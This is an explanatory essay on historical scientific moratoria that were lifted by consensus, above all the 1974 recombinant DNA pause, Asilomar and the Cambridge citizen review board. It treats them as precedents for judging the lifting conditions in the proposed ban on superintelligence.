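# Scientific moratoria lifted only by consensus, as precedents for a ban on superintelligence

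## Conditional moratoria and the proposed superintelligence ban

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released a one-sentence appeal about superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions were met. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". Its famous signatories drew news coverage that day, including Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and the United Kingdom (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent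 AI*, 2026).

Scientists and governments have halted research on terms like these before. In the 1970s biologists stopped certain experiments that join DNA from different organisms. Later halts covered human cloning, the replacement of faulty mitochondria in human eggs and embryos, genetic changes that children would inherit (germline modification), and experiments on dangerous microbes. A footnote in the Future of Life Institute's earlier open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), lists human cloning, human germline modification and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a microbe more dangerous) among the things on which society had "hit pause".

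Treaties offer less guidance. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight arms-control and environmental regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none had criteria for ending the regime entirely. Their drafters mainly wrote rules for states that want to leave before the goal is reached. Finke did not survey research moratoria, where conditions like those proposed in 2025 do appear.

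The superintelligence statement omits most of the details of how the prohibition would work. It does not specify who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists. The judgment could come from a national academy, a United Nations panel or a survey of researchers, and the result might depend on whether employees of AI companies count. The statement gives no test for either condition, so "strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. It also sets no date for a first review and does not specify which countries the prohibition would cover. Even the definition of superintelligence varies slightly. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a threshold that a system could reach well before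 "essentially all".

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected more to the condition for lifting the ban than to the ban itself. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* records the exchange. Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence forever, but the "until proven safe" part worried him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. The statement's condition is agreement among scientists, which is a lower bar than proof. Zvi, who signed it, doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for an acceptable level of risk. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied to Ball that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

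Tegmark's comparison with child labour seems right about the ban but unhelpful about how to lift it. Opponents of child labour did not propose allowing it again once experts agreed that it was safe, so nobody had to decide who counted as an expert. A ban with a condition for lifting it requires someone to judge whether that condition has been met.

### The biology behind the precedents

Nearly all the precedents come from biology, and a few terms recur in them. DNA is the two-stranded molecule that carries an organism's genetic instructions. Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have cut and joined in a new combination, sometimes from different species. According to *Recombinant DNA Technology*, a reference page from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), researchers typically put the engineered piece into a bacterium or yeast cell, which copies it along with its own DNA.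 The worries of the 1970s began because such a cell can also multiply and spread.

The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) defines a human embryo as the organism from shortly after fertilisation to the end of the eighth week. It starts as a single cell. In fertility treatment, it spends its first days in a laboratory dish, where a researcher can access its DNA.

Somatic cells are all the cells of the body except eggs, sperm and their precursors. A doctor who edits a patient's blood-forming cells to treat sickle-cell disease makes a somatic change, which the patient's children do not inherit. A change to an early embryo or to the germline, the lineage of cells that leads to eggs and sperm, can pass to every later generation. *Human genome editing*, an overview by the World Health Organization, separates laboratory work on germline cells that nobody will use for reproduction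 from heritable editing, where the edited embryo goes on to a pregnancy. Many of the proposed halts apply only to the pregnancy, not to the laboratory work.

Mitochondria, the small structures that produce a cell's energy, contain a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mother. Mitochondrial donation moves the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. This produces a heritable change without editing any genes.

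CRISPR made gene editing easy. Researchers adapted it from a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and NHGRI's *CRISPR* defines it as a technology for selectively modifying the DNA of living organisms. In its common form, a short "guide" molecule leads a cutting enzyme called Cas9 to a target that matches about 20 of the guide's chemical letters. The enzyme cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell repairs the break. The cell often rejoins the ends with small errors, which can disable a gene, but if the researcher supplies a template, the cell may copy the desired sequence into the gap. Arguments about safety often raise two faults. The enzyme may cut at a similar-looking site elsewhere (an off-target edit), and in an embryo the edit may work in only some cells (mosaicism). Mosaicism also makes edits hard to check, since a doctor who tests one cell learns little about its neighbours.

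### What makes a moratorium conditional

*Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) defines a moratorium as a temporary suspension of an activity that is otherwise permitted. It may last for a fixed term, usually extendable, or until some event ends it. A conditional moratorium is a halt that its makers intend to end when stated conditions are met. A lifting condition is what must be true before the halted activity may go ahead.

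It is easy to verify when a fixed-term pause has ended. The 2023 AI letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations proposed a ten-year halt to heritable editing in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). But the risk may be no smaller when the term ends, and Finke adds that AI developers who expect a limit to lapse could spend the term preparing for a burst of work at the end. According to Finke, a condition tied to real progress in safety tracks the danger better, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent in treaties.

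A permanent ban has no lifting condition. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* (2019), cites the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, whose Article 13 forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. Article 13 has no provision for lifting the ban once such changes become safe. Legislators can repeal a permanent ban, but they don't have to consider doing so, whatever scientists find.

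Ordinary regulation works case by case. In many countries, for example, an applicant who satisfies the rules for trials and treatments gets permission for somatic gene editing. Under a conditional moratorium, no applicant gets permission, however careful, until its condition is met for the field as a whole.

Real proposals can move between these types. In November 2025 the organisations behind the ten-year proposal restated it in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), writing that heritable editing must stay off-limits "until" the world has robust governance, a compelling medical justification and safety data across generations. These conditions replaced the fixed term and might take much longer than ten years to meet. The superintelligence statement is just as hard to classify. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it,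 called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "global ban".

Some of that disagreement is about scope. A halt can be partial. *Trust in Science*, a study of the 2015 calls for a partial halt to germline editing, describes how scientists discouraged clinical use of the tool while encouraging laboratory research on it. Zvi reads the superintelligence statement similarly, as barring projects with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence but allowing ordinary AI work to continue. It is less clear that anyone can draw that line in AI than in medicine, where a pregnancy separates research from clinical use.

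Kaan and colleagues also insist that a permanent or open-ended moratorium is a contradiction in terms. If so, a halt counts as a moratorium only if someone could in principle tell when the condition for lifting it has been met. If nobody could tell, the halt is in effect a permanent ban.

### Three kinds of consensus

Baylis wrote her 2019 article after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins and critics accused him of defying an international consensus. She found that the critics meant at least three different things by "consensus".

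Broad scientific consensus is wide agreement among the relevant experts, usually about whether something is safe or feasible. Political consensus is agreement among states, expressed in treaties and national laws. Broad societal consensus is wide agreement across society that a use is appropriate. Baylis, who favours it as the threshold for heritable editing, does not mean unanimity or majority rule. Each kind of consensus can exist without the others.

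Researchers in the field almost universally denounced cloning to produce a child, as the legal scholar Hank Greely recalled in 2015 in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*. But governments at the United Nations could not agree on how much a rule should restrict. Some had scientists already doing research that the text would have affected, according to Kaan and colleagues, and religious views of embryo research drove the position of others.

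Countries' laws on heritable editing were closer to agreement than expert opinion was. Baylis cites a 2014 survey of 39 countries in which 25 had a legal ban and four more had a ban in guidelines. Experts were more divided. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies concluded that such editing could be acceptable for serious conditions under strict oversight, and in 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, reached a similar view on different grounds. However, *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of position statements from around the world, found that most opposed heritable editing for the time being and that few bodies would go as far as the American committee.

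Societal consensus, unlike the other two, concerns whether to proceed at all. Soon after the twins' birth, the presidents of three scientific academies, two American and one Chinese, called for broad agreement on the criteria for proceeding with germline editing. Baylis objected that they were seeking agreement on how to proceed before society had decided whether to. Experts could agree completely on safety standards without settling that question.

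The first condition in the superintelligence statement is scientific consensus, which is an odd requirement because it concerns a forecast. Before anyone has built superintelligence, scientists would have to agree, based on theory and weaker systems, that developers *will* build it safely. The exact question put to the experts also matters. Finke compares a council that would estimate the chance of catastrophe, such as human extinction, over about 25 years with one that would only judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific technical problems. Governments might reject the broad estimate because they weigh the risks differently from the council. The narrow list is easier to check, but somebody must first decide that solving those problems is enough.

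"Public buy-in" resembles societal consensus but is probably weaker, because a company can win public support by advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing there that "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), since an angry public might not let the company build it. Baylis values societal consensus largely for the process of reaching it, and a sales campaign would not count as that process.

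Neither condition requires agreement among states, but a worldwide prohibition would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines how governments could carry out the statement through a treaty that might last for decades.

### Five questions for each case

According to Kaan and colleagues, the makers of a moratorium must specify what it forbids, what exceptions it allows, its legal and ethical basis, its term or trigger, and how it can have any real effect on sovereign states. This list becomes five questions when adapted to moratoria that have already run for some time.

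1. What did the condition require? Safety is the usual demand, but some conditions add medical need or public agreement, and the wording also fixes which activity stops.
2. Who judged it? In what Greely calls the Asilomar process, after the California conference centre where biologists met in 1975, scientists halt their own work until they can meet and sort out the issues. Governments imposed other halts from above, as the United States did in 2014 when it suspended funding for some virus research.
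3. On what evidence did the judges rely? They might use experiments, a review by specialists, a public consultation or a vote, and a condition about safety calls for different evidence from one about appropriateness.
4. Whom did the halt bind? A voluntary pause binds those who respect it, a funding rule binds grant holders, and a statute stops at the border. Kaan and colleagues warn that researchers may simply move to the countries with the least oversight.
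5. How did the halt end, or who breached it? Somebody may declare the condition satisfied, or replace it with a different one. People may also go ahead without waiting for either.

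## The 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium and how it ended

The recombinant DNA moratorium grew out of an experiment that Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned in 1971 and then gave up. She had intended to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After she described the plan at a summer course, Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for an institute that works on AI risk, quotes Mertz as recalling that she did not want to be responsible for even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of danger. Yi (2025) writes that the plans of Mertz and a fellow student, John Morrow, stirred both fear and excitement among biologists.

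The worry spread in June 1973 at a Gordon Research Conference, an informal meeting of specialists. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described an enzyme that cuts DNA, leaving "sticky" ends that join readily to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Joining DNA had previously required many enzymes and unusual skill, but now far more biologists could do it, with DNA from almost any two organisms. Those present voted overwhelmingly to alert the National Academy of Sciences and, by a smaller majority, to make their letter public. The meeting's two chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned in the letter that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines".

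The Academy gave the job to Berg, who was already uneasy. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists were writing to ask for plasmids (small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria), and some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. In April 1974 he met six colleagues for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. The group agreed to ask for a halt.

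### The letter and its lifting condition

On 26 July 1974, *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter signed by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring certain experiments until the molecules' potential hazards "have been better evaluated or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread".

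The "or" meant that scientists could satisfy the condition either by learning how dangerous the molecules were or by building a good enough barrier while remaining ignorant of the danger. The signatories set an even weaker condition in the letter's last paragraph, where they urged colleagues to wait until "attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and they had reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Neither wording required anyone to show that the experiments were safe.

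The signatories did not say who would decide when the moratorium could end, but they asked for a committee and an international meeting, either of which could do so. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, would set up the committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines. The scientists involved would hold the meeting early in 1975.

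The halt covered two groups of experiments. The first was building plasmids that might give bacteria a toxin or an antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, cancer-causing or otherwise, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA was a much larger area of research, and the signatories asked only that scientists weigh their plans for it carefully. They urged care because many animal cells carry sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.

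Richard Roblin, one of the signatories, later attributed this difference to what biologists knew at the time. They had some idea how a tumour virus might behave in a bacterium but could only guess about unknown stretches of animal DNA, and he thought caution should be based on knowledge rather than ignorance. One could as easily argue that ignorance calls for more caution. Grace reports another motive, that a short list was more likely to be accepted. The scope of the halt therefore reflected what colleagues would tolerate as well as the risk. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", with few experimental data.

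### From a halt to graded rules

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end and, if so, on what terms. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported their conclusion that most of the work should go ahead, provided that the strength of the containment matched the estimated risk as closely as possible.

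Containment was both physical and biological. Physical containment covered laboratory design and working practices, and had four levels. In minimal-risk laboratories, workers wore coats, did not eat or smoke, and disinfected spills promptly. Low-risk laboratories also banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, which was then common. Moderate-risk laboratories required gloves and negative air pressure, so that air flowed into the room. High-risk laboratories had airlocks, exit showers and treatment of all waste and exhaust air. Biological containment meant working with weakened organisms. If the host bacterium and the vector (the plasmid or virus that carries the new DNA) could barely grow outside the laboratory, an escape would matter less.

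For example, a researcher who wanted to cut up a rat's DNA at random and copy the pieces in *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector that demonstrably grew poorly outside it. The organisers thought that DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates such as rats was more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that could harm people. After fully characterising a harmless fragment, the researcher could move it to ordinary vectors, still in a moderate-risk laboratory, and then to a low-risk laboratory once safer hosts existed. A researcher working with frog DNA could have started in a low-risk laboratory with the safest host available.

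The effect of the new rules on the 1974 halt was mixed:

| Experiment | 1974 letter | Asilomar rules, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin genes in bacteria that lack them | Halt | Halt continues |
| New antibiotic resistance in human pathogens | Halt | Moderate- or high-risk laboratory, depending on the pathogen |
| Animal-virus DNA joined to plasmids | Halt | Moderate-risk laboratory and weakened hosts |
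| Random DNA fragments from warm-blooded animals | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk laboratory and weakened hosts |
| DNA from cold-blooded animals | Weigh carefully | Low-risk laboratory and the safest host available |
| DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | No separate rule | Halt |
| Cultures over 10 litres that could make harmful products | No separate rule | Halt |

The end of the moratorium made things harder for the researcher with the rat. The experiment had needed only careful thought under the letter, but now it needed a special room and a special bacterium. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, remembered being depressed after Asilomar because he could not see when his experiments would start. He waited about two years.

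The letter's condition had probably not been met in full. Scientists understood the hazards little better than before. The organisers wrote that assessing them had "proved to be extremely difficult", that estimates would at first be intuitive, and that nobody knew whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect higher organisms. They relied instead on the alternative condition, adequate means of preventing spread, although the most important safeguard did not yet exist. The participants were encouraged by the realisation that biologists *could* build weakened bacteria which would improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", and biologists did so soon afterwards. According to Grace, however, the Harvard geneticist George Church later found that the standard disabled strains could survive on nutrients from broken wild *E. coli*, which are plentiful in sewers and guts.

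### How the meeting reached agreement

Berg chose the final list of participants. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in the year of the conference, counted about 90 invitees from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries, all from molecular biology's elite. Nobody represented an organisation. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they file nothing until the conference ended, and a few lawyers and ethicists spoke.

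David Baltimore, another of the organisers, opened the meeting by telling the participants that if they could not reach consensus there was no one else to turn to. He also ruled out discussing the technique's use for genetic engineering, which he thought too bound up with values and politics, and its use in weapons. One working group nevertheless called in its report for a treaty against military uses.

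On the last evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what scientists and their institutions might owe if the research hurt anyone. Berg recalled that several scientists "blanched", and he believed the session changed the outcome. People who had thought the risks trivial now wanted some rules.

The organisers drafted the statement and planned to present it to the Academy as their own report. They did not want a vote because "we thought we would be voted down". On the final morning Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, asked for one anyway, and Berg agreed to a show of hands, starting with the first paragraph. One observer never counted more than five or six hands against. Stanley Cohen, whose work with Boyer had prompted the initial concern, recalled voting against letting the organisers write a statement afterwards and call it the consensus of the group. He saw only two other hands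 raised with his. One was Watson's, and the other may have been that of the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, whose name has a question mark beside it in the published account. Cohen and Watson had both signed the 1974 letter.

The text the others had approved was also not quite final, because the organisers went on editing it after the vote. Robert Sinsheimer, a participant, complained that the final report differed "in several significant respects" from the draft. Ephraim Anderson said that people had voted yes to meet the deadline, without knowing precisely what the document contained. Cohen also claimed that scientists with contrary views had been afraid to voice them, and a public show of hands would probably not have revealed such people. Even so, the margin was so wide that a majority of those in the room probably supported the statement's main points. Berg had invited them, and most of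 them wanted to use the technique.

### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

The new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met immediately after the conference and adopted the Asilomar draft as interim rules. Permanent rules took more than a year. The committee produced a draft in July 1975, and 48 biologists petitioned NIH, complaining that it "substantially" lowered the safety standards that scientists thought necessary. The committee went back over three competing drafts, and NIH issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976.

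The guidelines bound anyone who took NIH money, and a university that broke them could lose its grants. Companies were free to ignore them, but Berg and Baltimore say that companies complied anyway. Berg thinks they feared being picketed by their neighbours. Others were less willing to leave the matter to NIH. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own pause, and members of Congress introduced some sixteen bills, none of which became law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts that Congress was too divided to act.

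The organisers had always expected the rules to loosen as evidence came in, but NIH had not set a clear procedure for changing them. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that without one, any proposal to revise the guidelines could look like an attempt to violate them. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, worried that the committee was becoming a "ponderous" regulator. Fredrickson thought the strict rules had made it harder to find out how large the risks were, because testing a hazard often meant doing an experiment that they restricted.

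NIH relaxed the rules quickly in the early 1980s, after thousands of experiments without harm and similar moves in other countries. Some of the Asilomar organisers proposed abolishing the committee and making the rules voluntary. NIH kept the committee but cut the rules back in successive revisions. By about 1982 little of the original oversight remained, and local institutions ran what was left. No one formally declared that the 1974 condition had been met. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

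### Compliance and breaches

The pause seems to have held. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Grace agrees, though her evidence is largely the testimony of Berg and Singer, who had a stake in the pause's success. Robert Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, found no known violations. Nobody enforced the pause, so a quiet violation might have left no trace, but the field was small and competitive, and rivals would have had good reason to question a suspicious result. The pause also lasted only seven months, and everyone knew that a meeting was coming.

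The later guidelines were harder to keep. Cook-Deegan counts two violations, one inadvertent and one deliberate. The inadvertent one happened at UCSF, where several groups were racing others around the country to copy the first mammalian gene. UCSF researchers had designed a new plasmid, pBR322, which was easier to use than the alternatives and probably safer. The RAC approved it provisionally in January 1977, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it. Boyer phoned his laboratory from Miami with news of the approval, and someone there told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich thought the approval meant he could use the plasmid, and he began to copy the rat insulin gene. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid for the rat growth-hormone gene.

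Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified. An NIH official confirmed this to one of the laboratory directors on 1 March, and a day later Ullrich verified that he had the insulin gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. After NIH certified another plasmid in April, he repeated the work with it, though it was technically inferior to the first and less safe. The laboratory directors announced their success at a press conference in May but did not mention the breach. NIH certified pBR322 in July, after tests showed it was among the safest plasmids available.

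The public found out only on 30 September, from a reporter at *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realized their error. By Cook-Deegan's dates, six weeks passed between the laboratory meeting and the destruction, which makes that claim hard to believe. Some facts were still in dispute when he wrote, and a federal judge in a later patent case had cast doubt on the findings of the university's and NIH's investigations, neither of which led to any penalty.

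The breach did no physical harm, but Congress was considering much stricter legislation in the spring of 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks the violation could have led Congress to pass it if it had been known then. Scientists were asking to police themselves, and the public could not judge how well they did so without knowing about cases like this one.

In July 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately violated the guidelines by treating two patients who had the blood disease thalassaemia with recombinant DNA, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university's ethics committee rejected the plan the day after he had finished. Cline lost his department chair and several grants. At Harvard, Charles Thomas had openly called the hazards imaginary and lacked a required document, but investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules.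 Researchers could evidently obey rules they thought pointless. Cook-Deegan doubts that they would have done so for long if the guidelines had been more burdensome or less flexible, and he compares the 1974 pause to a few laps under a caution flag in a car race.

### The argument over who framed the question

The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whose history of the controversy Grace draws on throughout, objected that the organisers of Asilomar assessed only the hazards of experiments that the participants wanted to do, and left out commercial production, weapons and the engineering of human beings. Most participants came from fields that stood to gain from the research. Few came from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests. Krimsky believed the organisers feared losing control of the issues if they opened the meeting further. He also thought the burden of proof should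 have been on researchers to show that their work was safe, not on those who worried about a hazard to show that it was plausible. The historian Susan Wright and the science-policy scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut also fault the experts for narrowing a public question to one of laboratory safety.

Berg, Singer and Baltimore narrowed the agenda at Asilomar. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that this was deliberate, partly because the other applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent", and partly because experiments were waiting and three days were hardly enough to discuss their risks. Baltimore added that scientists felt unqualified to settle moral questions for everyone else. He and Berg, who both took part in the 2015 debate on germline editing, also came to think that Asilomar succeeded because it kept to science. They believed the same approach would fail for stem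 cells, where people disagree about religion and values.

On its own terms the defence is fairly strong. The meeting addressed the questions in the 1974 letter, which were whether certain molecules were dangerous and how to contain them. But many of the same people had written the letter. Whoever writes the condition for lifting a moratorium decides which objections will count, and nobody outside molecular biology helped write this one. Berg also expected others to deal with the wider issues as they became imminent, but the RAC did not write its first guidance for human gene therapy trials until 1984 and 1985, several years after Cline had treated his patients.

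A narrower and perhaps more damaging objection is that the participants were not obviously the right experts even on laboratory safety. Boyer admitted that they arrived "not knowing much about microbiology, infectious diseases and so on", and the conference statement acknowledges that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive in the wild or cause infection. Berg also noticed that scientists readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own.

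Writers returned to these arguments around the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*, an essay on the "dark side" of the meeting, acknowledges that Asilomar became a byword for scientific consensus and that its safety protocols remain in force in the United States. The framework has lasted better than the restrictions, most of which disappeared long ago. Money and weapons, both largely missing from the discussion in 1975, turned out to matter. Stanford and the University of California obtained a patent on Boyer and Cohen's technique, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, reports emerged that weapons researchers had used recombinant DNA to engineer pathogens. A longer agenda at Asilomar probably would not have stopped those researchers, but anyone who treats the meeting as a complete model for governing a technology has to explain why such large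 subjects were missing.

Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with Berg unwilling to answer when asked whether he regretted raising the alarm. Twenty-five years after the conference he had conceded that "we overestimated the risks", but added that they had no data and that caution was sensible. Watson came to regard the whole exercise as a mistake. The good outcome does not show whether the caution was justified, because researchers would have come to no harm under much weaker rules, or under none. Grace is unsure that the participants would have prolonged the halt if the experiments had looked more dangerous but the evidence had stayed thin, because they were eager to get on with their work and many of them believed that nobody should restrain science at all.

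## The Cambridge, Massachusetts, pause and its citizen review board

In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), halted the riskier recombinant DNA work for about seven months. It asked a panel of residents, none of them research scientists, to advise on whether the work should resume. Neither the Asilomar statement nor the NIH guidelines had given any role to the towns where scientists would do the experiments.

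### How Harvard's laboratory became a city matter

Harvard wanted to convert rooms in its Biological Laboratories into a P3 laboratory, the third of the four levels of physical containment in the NIH guidelines. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university announced a public meeting about the renovation in a local newspaper's classified pages that February, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and scientists worried about safety invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee review it. On 8 June the Boston Phoenix, a weekly paper, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary brought it to the attention of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

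Vellucci had been baiting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to ease the city's parking problems. In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a sceptical German history of the episode, Leber (2025) suspects that Vellucci took up the laboratory issue to win popularity. Scheffler also credits him with better motives. Vellucci's voters in industrial East Cambridge lived close to their workplaces, and he believed that his father had died of a disease contracted through work. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had also warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a day-care centre.

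The council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH issued its guidelines, and Maxine Singer came to explain them. In MIT's film of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", since most people in the room were laypeople. He asked whether they could guarantee that there was no risk. Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist behind the laboratory, replied that the risk was purely hypothetical. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist and member of Science for the People, pointed out that NIH both paid for the research and regulated it, and compared this to the tobacco industry writing guidelines for tobacco safety.

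Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work in the city. Ptashne protested that this would stop many low-containment experiments at both universities. On 7 July the council voted five to four for a narrower, three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Some later accounts describe a halt to all recombinant DNA research, but Science for the People complained at the time that the lower-risk work was continuing with hardly any physical containment. The council later extended the pause by three months and then by another 30 days.

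The pause affected very few laboratories. Harvard did not yet have a P3 laboratory to close. Dalton wrote in *DNA, Eventually*, a Harvard Crimson report, that the new rooms would not be ready until May or June 1977, so the last extension affected only MIT, where some were ready. Science for the People had wanted a national moratorium on combining genes from organisms that do not exchange them naturally. Its conditions for lifting the moratorium included a reassessment of the dangers and democratic procedures for deciding what to do about them. A city council could not have met such conditions, but it could decide what happened in laboratories in the city.

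Scientists in Cambridge observed the pause, and some residents held it against them. Bob Neer, who later chaired the city's biohazards committee, told the local news outlet Cambridge Day in 2026 that stopping was "noble", but that people took it as an admission of guilt because they assumed scientists would not have accepted limits on safe work.

### Nine residents and a question about public health

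The council had also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and left the city manager, James Sullivan, to choose its members. In the City of Cambridge's (1976) letter announcing the board, Sullivan explained why he had rejected two other designs. He thought a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have spent its time fighting over the neutral members. He decided against a panel of scientists because scientists were divided and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without "preconceived views". He decided to approach residents "from different walks of life" instead.

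The nine people he appointed included a nurse who also did social work, a nun who worked with the board of a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a neighbourhood activist, a former councillor, an infectious disease physician, Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who ran a business, and Sheldon Krimsky, who later became a historian and critic of Asilomar. The first chairman, the city's health commissioner Francis Comunale, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left four men and four women to decide, and Hayes became chairman.

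Sullivan had picked the members without a lottery or election, and a less fair-minded official could have picked a board to suit himself. Park and Thacher (1977) admired the board in *Dealing With Experts*, an account in Science for the People's magazine, but warned that other cities could not count on this procedure. The board also had a member with prior sympathies, since Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People.

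The board had to consider whether P3 research in Cambridge "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". It could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and for reports from their safety committees, and it could hire consultants if Sullivan agreed. Sullivan did not ask it whether the research was worth doing, or what people might eventually do with the technique. In its report, the board acknowledged that genetic research raised "profound philosophical issues" outside its charge, and said these needed the broadest possible public discussion.

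Park and Thacher thought the board had missed the central questions, such as who would gain from genetic engineering and who would bear the risk. The geneticist George Church, then a young researcher at Harvard, later complained that the debate was nearly all about accidents and that people "completely ignored" deliberate misuse. The organisers of Asilomar had set such subjects aside. The Cambridge city manager did the same when he wrote the board's instructions, because a city had legal power over threats to its residents' health but hardly any over the ethics of genetics.

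### How the board reached its verdict

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Park and Thacher write that it met "biweekly" for over four months. Cambridge Day reports that it met twice a week, which fits the total better, since meetings every two weeks would have had to last about eleven hours each. At 100 hours each, the eight voting members spent about 800 hours in total, not counting reading time.

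Witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians, and the board members heard both sides much as a jury would. This was probably an improvement on the council's hearings. Science for the People complained that Harvard's representatives had drawn up the list of speakers for and against at those hearings. Scheffler describes the board as a "citizens' court" that required proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city.

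Probably no one could have met that standard in 1976. Krimsky wrote afterwards that the scientists who called the work free of risk had little hard data. They reasoned from analogy and evolutionary theory, or extrapolated far from a few results, and some board members doubted that results obtained under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. Yet all the voting members agreed to let P3 research go ahead. Like the participants at Asilomar, they relied on better containment without settling how large the danger was.

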